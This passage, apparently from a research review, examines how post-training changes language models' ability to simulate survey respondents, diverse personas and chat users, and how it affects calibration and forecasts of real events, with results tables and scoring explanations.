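The economic questions cover only one topic. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested 45 models on 20 datasets, which include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, choices between gambles, personality tests and ratings of jokes. Their score compares a model's total variation distance with that of an even split:

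**score = 100 × (1 − model's distance / average distance of an even split)**

Suppose people split 70/30 on a question, and predicting an even split is off by 0.2 on average across all the questions in the dataset. A model that predicts 80/20 scores 50, and one that predicts 95/5 scores −25. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and the best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9. Ten models scored below zero.

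Post-training raised the scores of most large models and lowered the scores of several small ones. The OLMo 2 checkpoints show how the score changed at each stage.

| Size | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| 13B | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32B | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

In the two larger models, DPO improved the predictions. When Jang and colleagues had OLMo 2 sample from stated distributions, DPO instead increased the error. The difference makes sense if preference training narrows the range of answers a model samples but makes a capable model better at stating percentages.

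The effect of post-training also depended on how much people disagreed. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are evenly split. Across 13 matched pairs, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and became a loss at an entropy of about 0.8, which on a yes-or-no question is a split of about 76 to 24. The 70/30 question is therefore just past the point where post-training starts to lower the score.

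The correlation between disagreement and the benefit of post-training was −0.94 when averaged over groups of questions. The trend was much looser for individual questions, where a regression on disagreement, dataset and model explained only 17% of the variation in error.

Hu and colleagues see the pattern as evidence that preference training concentrates a model's predictions on one answer and discards diverse opinions. But a model that always predicted an even split would produce a similar pattern, because an even split is close to the truth where people disagree most. Several base models were not far from this. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.2 overall, hardly better than an even split. Some of the base models' advantage on divisive questions may come from flat predictions rather than from information about how people divide. Comparing the base models with an even split at each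 level of disagreement would show how much.

### Different methods for base and post-trained models

Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from the base models but asked the post-trained models for percentages, because the post-trained models scored far worse with token probabilities, often well below zero. Every comparison between a base model and its post-trained version therefore changes both the training and the method of getting predictions. If they had used token probabilities for both, post-training would have looked much more harmful.

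The problem affects their attempt to explain how post-training changes the score. They used a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that works through an intermediate variable, here the entropy of the model's prediction, and the part that does not. Post-training lowered entropy by about 0.11, and each unit of entropy added about 15.6 points to the score, so the narrower predictions lowered the score by 1.74 points. The rest of the effect was a gain of 6.46 points, which leaves a net gain of 4.72.

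Hu and colleagues attribute the 6.46 points to the models following instructions better and reasoning better about the people described. That figure also includes any benefit from asking for percentages instead of reading token probabilities. The loss of 1.74 points is also hard to interpret, because it measures how narrow the stated percentages are. If the researchers had sampled answers from the same models, the narrowing would probably have caused a much larger loss.

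Grief-Albert and colleagues tested base models that describe the distribution, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the method from that of post-training. For Olmo 3 32B, switching from the base model's samples to its description lowers the distance from 0.274 to 0.223, and switching to the post-trained model's description lowers it to 0.185. The change of method thus accounts for a little over half of the improvement, and the share is about the same for Qwen3 14B. These shares are only a rough guide to the larger study, because the two studies use different questions and sample differently.

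One comparison in the larger study avoids the problem because Hu and colleagues used token probabilities for both models. Centaur, which was trained on psychology experiments, scored 8.5, while its base model scored 1.2.

### Differences between groups

Researchers often care more about how groups differ than about the total. For every pair of their six groups, Grief-Albert and colleagues compared the distance between the groups' sampled answers with the real distance. The differences were about 70% of their real size in the base models' answers and 2.0 to 2.2 times their real size in the post-trained models' answers. The base models also ranked the pairs by distance more accurately, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, against 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained models.

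The base models probably shrink the differences between groups by more than 30%, because sampling noise makes the groups look further apart than they are in the models' underlying predictions. Only about 80 of every 100 replies were usable, and two samples of 80 replies from identical groups would differ by about 0.10 by chance.

Asking for percentages does not reliably remove the exaggeration in post-trained models. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four post-trained models play real respondents with given demographics and answer questions from the American General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in answers a person's group explains. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but explained 60% to 69% in the models' answers.

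Asking for percentages instead of single answers helped in some cases. It lowered the excess for Llama 3.3 70B on the World Values Survey from 14 percentage points to 5. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, the median excess over all the American questions was 8 points with single answers and 10 with percentages.

The exaggeration seems to depend on the attribute. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of Lithuanian employees and had them fill in a questionnaire about work. They then changed one fact in each profile and ran the models again. Making an employee a manager, or the reverse, moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations on average, close to the difference of 0.46 between real managers and non-managers. Changing the employee's gender moved them by 0.06, and the real answers showed no clear gender difference. Grief-Albert and colleagues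 may have found such large exaggerations because four of their six groups were political.

Hu and colleagues asked five post-trained models for percentages and also found political and religious groups the hardest to predict. The score fell by 1.2 points when the models had to predict the answers of men or women instead of the whole population, by 1.5 points for age groups, by 5.0 for groups defined by political views, and by 9.9 for groups defined by religious practice. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ most, so the drops should be smaller on typical questions.

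### Choosing a method for population totals

The evidence favors asking a strong post-trained model to state the percentages when predicting the opinions of a whole population. In Chen and colleagues' American data, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real answers was 0.011 to 0.023 when the models gave percentages and 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave single answers. The gap was even larger in the World Values Survey. Özkan's *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) reports the same for agents based on 2,414 respondents to that survey. When each agent answered separately, the answers clustered on one option, while asking once for the whole distribution kept a realistic spread.

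A researcher can also ask for percentages for each simulated person and then average them. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared this with seven other answer formats, using ten post-trained models, four surveys and 32 million simulated answers. In three surveys, the averaged percentages came closest to the real distributions within groups. In the fourth, on the 2025 German election, the best method was to let the model write freely and then turn its text into percentages. Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities, which often matched people poorly and changed when the options were relabeled or reversed.

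*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) also averages the percentages that each persona states. Researchers can then reweight the personas to match a new population, such as one with more retirees. But the overall average can be accurate even when the estimates for each group are wrong. Suppose two parties are the same size, and 70% of one and 30% of the other agree with a statement. If the model predicts 90% and 10%, the errors cancel out and the average is still 50%.

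Extra reasoning probably doesn't help enough to justify the added computation. Hu and colleagues found that a reasoning budget lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 40.8 to 39.5, while more reasoning effort raised o4-mini's from 27.8 to 29.0. Ahnert and colleagues found no consistent gain either.

Even the best predictions are much less accurate than a large poll. On a question that splits people 40/30/20/10, a random sample of 1,000 people would have an average total variation distance of about 0.02. Claude Opus 4.6's distance of 0.142 is about what a random sample of 20 people would give. A small survey of the right population may be more accurate than any of these models, so stated percentages are most useful for quick estimates before a survey or when there is no time to run one.

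### Choosing a method for individual respondents

A short demographic profile is not enough to predict what a particular person will say. Chen and colleagues compared their models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. On the American questions, the best model tied with the table at 58.9% correct, while a simple logistic regression reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the best model was right 27.7% of the time, compared with 38.8% for the table. The models' percentages also had a higher log loss than the table's, so the result doesn't depend on counting only the top choice.

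The table has an advantage because it uses real answers to the same question, which a researcher with a new question does not have. But the comparison shows that a model adds little when such answers exist. For single predictions, Ahnert and colleagues got the best results on all three election surveys by restricting the model to one valid option. This format suits the task because the best single guess is the most likely answer, so a narrow spread of answers does no harm.

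More information about the person helps somewhat. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) gave models a real person's answers to one psychological questionnaire and had them fill in another. The simulated scores correlated with the person's real scores at only 0.15 to 0.21 on average. The correlation rose to 0.42 for the one model they tested with answers to 14 questionnaires. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), however, adding detail to the personas did not make the models accurate about individuals, even though the models' average answers to 133 questions correlated with people's averages at 0.77.

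Other researchers need simulated respondents whose answers to different questions correlate as real people's do, for instance to test a new questionnaire. Separate percentages for each question don't capture those correlations. Having a post-trained model fill in the whole questionnaire at once makes them too strong. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a test with 68 questions, reports a median correlation between questions of 0.36 in the models' answers, compared with 0.22 among 263 people.

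This difference would mislead someone who is testing a questionnaire. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of reliability, depends on the number of questions k and the average correlation r between them. In its standardized form,

alpha = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r).

On a ten-question scale, a correlation of 0.22 gives an alpha of 0.74, and 0.36 gives 0.85. With real people, the scale would need about 20 questions to reach 0.85, so the simulated answers would make a mediocre scale look good.

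Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also found that their models' answers were too consistent. They compared the models with a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that generates random answers with the same spread and correlations as its data. Their score, on which 1 is best, combined several properties of the answers, including distribution, correlations and reliability. The best language model scored 0.81, a copula fitted to the answers of 163 other employees scored 0.82, and the real answers of the people the models were simulating scored 0.89. Researchers who already have a sample from the same questionnaire can therefore generate equally realistic respondents without a language model.

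Without such a sample, a model may still show which traits go together. Lee and Wang compared simulated and real correlations for 139 combinations of questionnaires. The simulated correlation had the right sign in 83% to 87% of them, and the two sets of correlations agreed at 0.70 to 0.73. The sizes of the correlations were much less accurate. In the largest category, 75 combinations of loosely related questionnaires, the average error was between 0.19 and 0.30, while guessing the average real correlation every time would have given an error of at most 0.15. Some of the models' error is noise, since each simulated correlation came from only 40 people. Raising the temperature, which can make answers more varied, increased the error in all three models.

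None of these studies of connected answers compares base models with their post-trained versions. Grief-Albert and colleagues recommend base models for generating individual respondents, and their results support this for the spread of answers and differences between groups. But they scored each question separately, so it is still unknown whether a base model's simulated Democrat would give answers on taxes, wages and welfare that fit together. Their interview format would make this easy to test, because a base model could answer the whole questionnaire in one interview, with its earlier answers in its context. Until then, a survey researcher who needs connected answers should check the correlations on a small real sample, or use a model trained on complete questionnaires, as Huang and colleagues did.

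## Whether simulated people differ from one another as real people do

A simulated population can have the right average even if its members are far too alike. Suppose half of a real population rates a policy 2 out of 7 and the other half rates it 6, for an average of 4. If every simulated person answers 4, the simulation matches that average but has none of the variation. If half the simulated people answer 1 and half answer 5, they differ from one another as much as the real people do, but their average is one point too low.

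A simulation could even get both right and still fail. Each simulated person might choose 2 or 6 at random every time the researcher asks. The totals would match, but half of these people would change their answer the second time, while most real people would repeat theirs. The simulated people would not really differ from one another, because each would be equally likely to give either answer. To detect this, a researcher has to question each person more than once and compare the variation within individuals to the variation between them.

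Post-trained models usually produce too little variety. According to *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, the digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested varied less than real people on 154 of 164 outcomes. Suchecki and Florès found a less obvious shortfall in the respondents they simulated from European survey profiles. Their figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers had 89% of the variance of people's answers, but most of the model's variance came from differences between profiles. The variance that the profiles did not explain was about a third of the human amount for Gemini and about a fifth for GPT-5-mini.

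The simulated respondents also differed in fewer ways. Over 15 questions, people's answers varied along nearly ten effective dimensions, while the models' answers varied along about five. The number of effective dimensions would be 15 if the answers to each question varied independently of the others, and 1 if a single trait determined them all.

### Colors and concepts

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) compared variation within and between individuals on two tasks that people had already done. In the first, people saw a word such as "chalk" or "obligation" and picked the color they most associated with it from 88 options. Each person did this twice per word. The models did the same for 199 words, giving each color as a six-digit code.

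Murthy and colleagues simulated 150 people by putting a different persona before the question each time, giving a race, gender, hometown, age and occupation. In two control conditions, they replaced the persona with unrelated text or scrambled words. They also tried higher temperatures without added text.

The score compares the distance between one person's two colors with the average distance between different people's colors. If everyone shares the same associations, the two distances should be about equal. The score is the average absolute difference between these distances, divided by √2. If one person's choices are typically 20 units apart and different people's are 42 apart, the score is about 15.6, close to the human average of 15.82.

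No model came near the human score. Models with preference training scored about 0.5 points lower than models with only earlier stages of fine-tuning. This drop is small compared with the gap between the models and people, and it didn't appear in the Gemma models at higher temperatures.

Randomness alone can raise the score, because the score takes the absolute difference separately for each person. Suppose everyone associates "obligation" equally with two colors 100 units apart and picks one at random each time. One person's choices are then either 0 or 100 apart, while different people's choices are 50 apart on average, so the difference is always 50. It would also be 50 if half of the people always picked one color and half always picked the other. This casts doubt on the study's finding that unrelated or scrambled text increased diversity more than personas did, since such text may only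 have made each individual's answers more erratic.

In the second task, people judged similarities among animals and among American politicians, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical model grouped people by their answers and estimated the probability that the population held more than one concept of each animal or politician. This probability averaged 43% for animals and 69% for politicians. Most language models fell well short of these figures, though a few without preference training reached them. Preference training lowered the probability by about eight percentage points. The models generally showed no more diversity about politicians than about animals.

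These results compare stages of post-training. Murthy and colleagues dropped the study's only base model, Llama 2 7B, from both tasks because it gave so many invalid answers. Murthy, Ullman and Hu's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (2025), a summary for Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes aligned models as less diverse than "their base or instruction fine-tuned counterparts", but the evidence supports only the comparison with instruction-tuned models. All the models had just 7 billion parameters.

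### Life stories written by base models

Base models can produce many different individuals if the prompt lets them write as different people. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) collected about 10,000 life stories by giving base models prompts such as "Tell me about yourself". They then asked the model demographic questions about each narrator, matched the narrators to real respondents in Pew surveys, and had the model answer the survey as a continuation of each story.

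The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers in one of the surveys. Two random halves of the human sample differed by 0.057.

| Information about the person | Llama 3 70B, base → post-trained | Mixtral 8x22B, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Short biography | 0.254 → 0.462 | 0.260 → 0.532 |
| Demographic questions and answers | 0.238 → 0.422 | 0.347 → 0.567 |
| Life story | 0.227 → 0.413 | 0.247 → 0.472 |

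The choice of model mattered far more than the life story. For Llama 3, replacing demographic facts with a life story reduced the distance by about 0.01, while replacing the post-trained model with the base model reduced it by almost 0.19. Moon and colleagues also found that post-trained models wrote short, evasive life stories.

Moon and colleagues partly answer whether a base model's simulated respondents give answers that fit together. They compared the correlations between questions in the simulated and real answers, and the base model came closer to people in nine of ten comparisons. But the survey test used only six to eight questions, and even the best simulation's correlations differed from the human ones about twice as much as those of two halves of the human sample differed from each other.

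Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, made the stories longer by having base models answer a series of interview questions. A second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones, such as a narrator who grows up in California and later claims to have always lived in another state. In one test, this filter reduced the distance between simulated and real people's answers by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

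They also compared these simulated people with GPT-4o agents, which reasoned from expert-style summaries of the life stories. In one survey, Democrats and Republicans rated each party on traits such as morality and intelligence. The table shows the gap between the two groups' average ratings and the standard deviation within the groups, calculated from the gap and the reported effect size. Both figures are averages over the survey's two party measures.

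| Respondents | Gap between groups | Standard deviation within groups |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.62 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o agents | 1.38 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, base, with life stories | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The GPT-4o agents came fairly close to the real gap but varied only half as much as people did. The Qwen base model varied about as much as people but showed only half the gap, and two Mistral base models varied more than people. The GPT-4o agents differed from the base models in method as well as model, so post-training may not explain all of the contrast.

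Longer persona descriptions can make simulations less accurate. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, started with census facts and had models add more and more detail. The more the models wrote, the further simulated elections drifted from the real results. With the most detailed personas, every state voted Democratic in Llama 3.1 70B's simulation of the 2024 election. These personas also tended to prefer *La La Land* to *Transformers* and liberal arts degrees to technical ones.

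One possible explanation is that Kang and colleagues let a base model invent a person freely and matched demographics afterward, whereas the census personas came from a model embellishing given profiles. Moon and colleagues tried both approaches with base models. Free invention worked better for Llama 3 in all three surveys, but embellishing a profile worked better for Mixtral, so the order of the steps can't explain everything. Researchers can now test such choices more easily with *Anamnesis* (2026), an open platform that generates life stories, matches them to a target population and runs surveys on them.

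### Playing the user in a conversation

Developers often test assistants by having another assistant play the user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) compared assistants in this role with UserLM-8b, a model they trained to predict the user's side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. They built UserLM-8b from the base version of Llama 3 8B and gave it a short summary of what the user wanted.

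| Measure | GPT-4o playing the user | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 74% | 95% | 94% |
| Words copied from the summary | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| AI detector's confidence that a person wrote the message | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| Stays in the user's role | 39% | 94% | not measured |

Researchers tested whether a model stayed in role by having it play a user who asks a multiple-choice question. The assistant replied that it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, then answered its own question in 61% of conversations. This fits the persona account, in which the Assistant remains present while playing someone else.

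Without further training, base models did not predict users better than instruction-tuned models did. On held-out ChatGPT conversations, perplexity on the users' messages was 98 for the base version of Llama 3 8B and 26 for the instruction-tuned version. Adding the summary to the prompt lowered perplexity to 48 for the base version and 21 for the instruction-tuned version. Because the summary helped the base model much more, that model may have done worse simply because it had too little context to identify the kind of document.

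The order reversed after both versions were trained on users' messages. On a second collection of conversations, the model trained from the base version had a perplexity of at most 14.9, compared with 27.3 for the one trained from the instruction-tuned version. Li and colleagues found a similar lasting disadvantage in 2024 when they retrained post-trained models on ordinary text.

GPT-4o solved 74.6% of coding and math tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic, though it could be too low. UserLM-8b often added demands that were not part of the task, such as a ban on certain functions. Real users do this too, but the study did not measure how often.

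Tests with real people can show which simulated users are most useful. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained assistants against different simulated users and then had real people use the assistants. The assistants differed most on open-ended tasks such as creative writing, where a simulated user can drift further from realistic behavior with each turn.

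### Differences in written style

Post-training also changes how simulated people write, and the change depends on the genre. Milička and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's chat version with a text-completion version. On two of their style dimensions, fiction shifted strongly while journalism and academic writing stayed about the same. The completion version had also gone through RLHF, so the comparison cannot show the full effect of post-training.

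Most models spelled things out more than the human writers did, relying less on the reader already knowing the situation. An older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, came close to the human writers on this measure. Milička and colleagues suggest that this is partly because it was trained on text written before language models were common. Newer base models may have picked up some of the AI assistants' style from the web.

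Changing the temperature from 0 to 1 had no systematic effect on style, but prompting GPT-3.5 with the long instructions that ChatGPT used at the time moved its English further from the human texts.

### Whether better prompts restore variety

Since prompts have a strong effect, one could object that post-trained models can produce enough variety and researchers just ask for it badly. The best evidence for this is *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026). They used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and keep the improvements, to find programs that create varied personas. The post-trained version of Gemma 3 27B wrote the personas and answered questions as each of them.

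Paglieri and colleagues then compared 100 personas with 1,000 real people on a personality test that was not used in the search. The personas covered 62.9% of the range of human results, compared with 54.1% for a program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to maximize diversity and 28.1% for personas with only names. Nearly all of the 100 personas stayed within the range of real people. In a scene about a car crash, the simpler personas remained polite to a distracted driver who had badly damaged their car, while some of the new personas got angry.

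Prompts can also improve simulated users. *SimulatorArena* (2025) compares simulated users with people in 909 real conversations about math tutoring and document writing. Adding a profile of the user's knowledge and writing style to the prompt raised the correlation between the simulators' judgments of assistants and people's judgments from 0.61 to 0.77.

Other careful prompts have achieved much less. Naous and colleagues told GPT-4o to spread its request over several messages, keep them short and make occasional typos, but the AI detector still identified nearly all its messages as AI-written. Suchecki and Florès found that repeating the same prompt produced only 12% as much variation as profiles leave unexplained among real people.

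In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) argue that no fixed persona can be detailed enough, because people behave differently in different situations. They prove, under two assumptions, that simulations with fixed personas cannot reproduce the part of a population's behavior that is specific to its circumstances, no matter how large the model is. If they are right, the same limit applies to base models given fixed life stories.

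Prompting seems to work best when the researcher can list in advance how people should differ. Paglieri and colleagues' programs start with a list of traits and assign each persona a position on them, so much of the variety comes from the program. One of the programs they started from used a quasi-random number sequence to choose those positions. Differences that nobody listed must still come from the model. Running the same personas through the base version of Gemma 3 27B would show how many of those differences post-training has removed.

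## Whether post-training harms forecasts of real events

An election or an epidemic has only one outcome, unlike a survey question, and a forecaster only has to give that outcome an accurate probability. Post-training prepares models for factual questions, so it might do less harm to forecasts of these events, or even improve them.

### The Brier score and CRPS

The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

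For forecasts of a quantity, researchers can use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), as Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. It applies the Brier score at every possible threshold and adds up the results:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz.

F(z) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be at most z, and y is the actual value. The term 1[z ≥ y] equals 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise.

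Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of 100 flu cases next month and a 20% chance of 1,000, and there turn out to be 100. For every threshold between 100 and 1,000, the forecaster gave an 80% chance that cases would stay below it, and they did, so the squared error is 0.04. Multiplying this by the range of 900 cases gives a CRPS of 36 cases. If the forecast is a single number, CRPS is its distance from the actual value.

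### Calibration before and after preference training

The first evidence of harm came from questions with known answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an Anthropic paper on calibration, briefly tested models trained with RLHF. They looked very miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this across several tasks. The paper warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

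OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report showed a similar decline in calibration but, according to *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), did not analyze how the model's probabilities had shifted. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that RLHF also generally worsened the calibration of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and proposed asking models to state their confidence instead of reading their token probabilities. For ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, stated confidence combined with temperature scaling often cut the calibration error by more than half.

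However, stated confidence does not always close the gap with base models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked their six model pairs whether each option on a multiple-choice test was correct. They measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", by a stated percentage, and by phrases such as "somewhat high". The post-trained model was worse calibrated than its base model in every pair and by every method. When the researchers read the answer probabilities directly, without a chat template, post-training raised the Brier score by an average of 0.065, so the added confidence worsened the score more than the higher accuracy improved it.

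Researchers disagree about which stage of post-training harms calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) attributes the harm to instruction tuning, especially on poorly distributed synthetic data, and found that RLHF afterwards did little more. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base and supervised versions of Mistral 7B were better calibrated than a version also trained with DPO. They note that the loss used in supervised training rewards accurate probabilities, while the DPO loss does not.

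These findings may be compatible. Training with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities calibrates a model on data like its training data, so supervised training on unusual answers could harm calibration on other data. If instruction tuning has already made a model overconfident, RLHF can do less further damage to its calibration.

### Forecasts of growth that later breaks

Questions with known answers are an imperfect test of forecasting, because a model may have memorized the answers. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (2023) tested forecasting more directly by having models continue real series of numbers written as text, such as counts of airline passengers. Llama 2's chat versions typically scored markedly worse on CRPS than their base models, though larger chat versions still did better than smaller ones. GPT-4 also did worse than GPT-3, but it splits numbers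 into tokens differently, so post-training may not be the reason.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, ran a larger test of this kind with the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 at 70 and 405 billion parameters. They simulated 100 epidemics in which infections grow exponentially until a public-health measure makes them fall. They gave each model 60 steps of the rising phase as numbers, with no instructions or labels, and had it continue the series ten times. A second set of 100 series grew linearly throughout. The table shows the results 210 steps ahead.

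| Series and model size | Average CRPS, base → post-trained | Median CRPS, base → post-trained | Series where post-training raised CRPS at least tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics, 70B | 3,100 → 1.1 million | 190 → 230 | 41% |
| Epidemics, 405B | 67,000 → 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 680 → 23,000 | 63% |
| Straight lines, 70B | 6.04 → 7.25 | 5.29 → 6.39 | 0% |
| Straight lines, 405B | 5.77 → 5.77 | 5.40 → 5.42 | 0% |

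The averages exclude the most extreme series at both ends, yet the largest model's error is still millions of times the population of the Earth. The prompt did not identify the numbers as counts of people, so it contained no information that growth had to stop.

Larger model size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and the two effects compounded. In the smaller model, post-training hardly changed the error on a typical epidemic but made it very large on many others. In the larger model, it raised the typical error 34-fold. Post-training did no clear harm at either size 16 steps ahead, but by 90 steps it raised the error at least tenfold in 27% of epidemics for the smaller model and 51% for the larger one.

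An unfamiliar prompt can't easily explain this damage. The straight lines were also given as bare numbers, an odd input for an assistant, and post-training did little or no harm there. However, the experiment treats all of Llama's post-training as one step, so the damage may not come from preference training. The straight lines also lack both the exponential growth and the crash, so the comparison can't show which of them matters.

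Another experiment by Merrill and colleagues separates the effect of growth from that of the crash, but it tested only post-trained models. Among about 30 models from seven companies, the more capable ones made worse forecasts of the epidemics and better forecasts of straight-line series that suddenly dropped. The harm therefore seems to require accelerating growth as well as a sudden drop. Merrill and colleagues think that capable models detect such growth more precisely and give it more weight. These models raise the upper end of their forecasts and leave the lower end about where it was, so the range widens. This error differs from the one in surveys, where post-training concentrates responses on one answer.

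The more capable models also did worse on real data with this shape, including COVID-19 cases, house prices before the 2008 crash and hyperinflation. The best evidence comes from measles data for the United States between 1928 and 1962, because the researchers did not select seasons by how they ended. In 1,339 seasons from different states, the more capable models forecast better two weeks ahead but worse 16 to 20 weeks ahead. These tests included no base models, so they don't show whether post-training harms forecasts.

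In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to forecast Brazilian prices in the late 1980s. It wrote that a currency reform might end the inflation but followed the trend anyway, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high. When the researchers asked four models directly about the hyperinflation episodes, the models recognized the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. In Jang and colleagues' tests, asking a model for percentages usually produced answers that reflected its knowledge. In the hyperinflation forecasts, the models had the relevant knowledge, but even the distributions they described did not reflect it.

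### How a yes-or-no question can hide the error

Most forecasting benchmarks use only yes-or-no questions. Suppose a second flu forecaster also gives an 80% chance of 100 cases, but puts the remaining 20% on 10,000 cases instead of 1,000. If there are 100 cases, this forecaster's CRPS is 0.04 × 9,900 = 396, eleven times the first forecaster's. But if the question is whether there will be more than 500 cases, both forecasters answer 20% and get a Brier score of 0.04, because the score doesn't depend on how far above 500 their forecasts go.

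Merrill and colleagues found this reversal in forecasts about a computer strategy game. More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a civilization's treasury would grow. When the models gave five quantiles for the same kinds of quantity, the more capable ones had worse continuous ranked probability scores (CRPS) at the longest horizon. Brier scores calculated from these quantile forecasts still favored the more capable models, so the question format did not cause the reversal.

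The results for the Llama pairs include only CRPS, so it is unknown whether a yes-or-no score would also hide the damage from post-training there. The choice of score should depend on the decision the forecast is used for. The difference between 1,000 and 10,000 cases matters to a hospital planning its beds, even though it doesn't affect a bet on whether cases will pass 500.

### Matched pairs on real outcomes

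Direct comparisons of base and post-trained models on real events are very rare. The closest is BrainBench, a test of whether models can predict the results of neuroscience experiments. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took 200 recent abstracts and wrote a second version of each with a different result. They counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's prediction.

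Base models were more accurate than their chat or instruction-tuned counterparts by about two to four percentage points across six pairs. The models averaged 81.4% and human experts 63.4%. Overconfidence can't explain the difference between base and tuned models, because the test scores only which version of a text the model assigns a higher probability.

The result still may not carry over to ordinary forecasting. Post-training makes models worse at predicting text in general, and Luo and colleagues measured predictions by the probability a model assigned to a whole abstract. A post-trained model might choose the right result more often if it were given a description of the experiment and asked what happened. Testing the base and post-trained versions of each model both ways would show how much of the gap comes from the method.

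Studies of yes-or-no questions about world events have mostly not tested base models. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) tested 14 instruction-tuned models. Without added news, most scored around 0.25 or worse, and the best scored 0.208, compared with 0.149 for a crowd of people. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gave six post-trained models questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On questions settled after June 2025, the four Claude models scored 0.183 to 0.192 without any search. A forecast that gave every question the same probability, equal to the overall share that resolved yes, would have scored about 0.216. Newer Claude versions did no better than older ones.

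Even a study that included both versions would have to guard against answers leaking into the training data. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) compared 15 models on market questions and found that frontier models led small ones by 35.8%. The lead fell to 8.9% on questions settled after every model's training data ended. Comparing two versions of the same model reduces this problem because they share their pretraining data, but post-training may add more recent information. A fair test would need questions settled after both stages of training.

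### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Post-training can also target forecasting directly. Once the outcome is known, the model receives a score for its predicted probability instead of a human rating. A reward based on the Brier score or log loss favors honest probabilities, unlike a reward for agreement.

Turtel and coauthors have tested this in three studies. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10,000 Polymarket questions with news headlines from before each forecast, and later added 100,000 machine-written questions. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,120 questions generated from news articles and tested it on questions people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues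 (2026) trained on 7,076 questions about events in the news.

| Starting model | Reward | Test questions | Brier score, before → after | Calibration error, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Brier | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 |
| Qwen3 32B | Log | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Log | 965 from news events | 0.186 → 0.165 | 0.110 → 0.043 |

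The trained 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.190 (lower is better), which beat OpenAI's much larger o1 at 0.202 but remained well behind the market price at 0.151. Part of its gain came from combining seven forecasts per question. The trained Qwen3 32B also beat a Qwen3 model seven times its size. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained version only lowered its score from 0.247 to 0.239.

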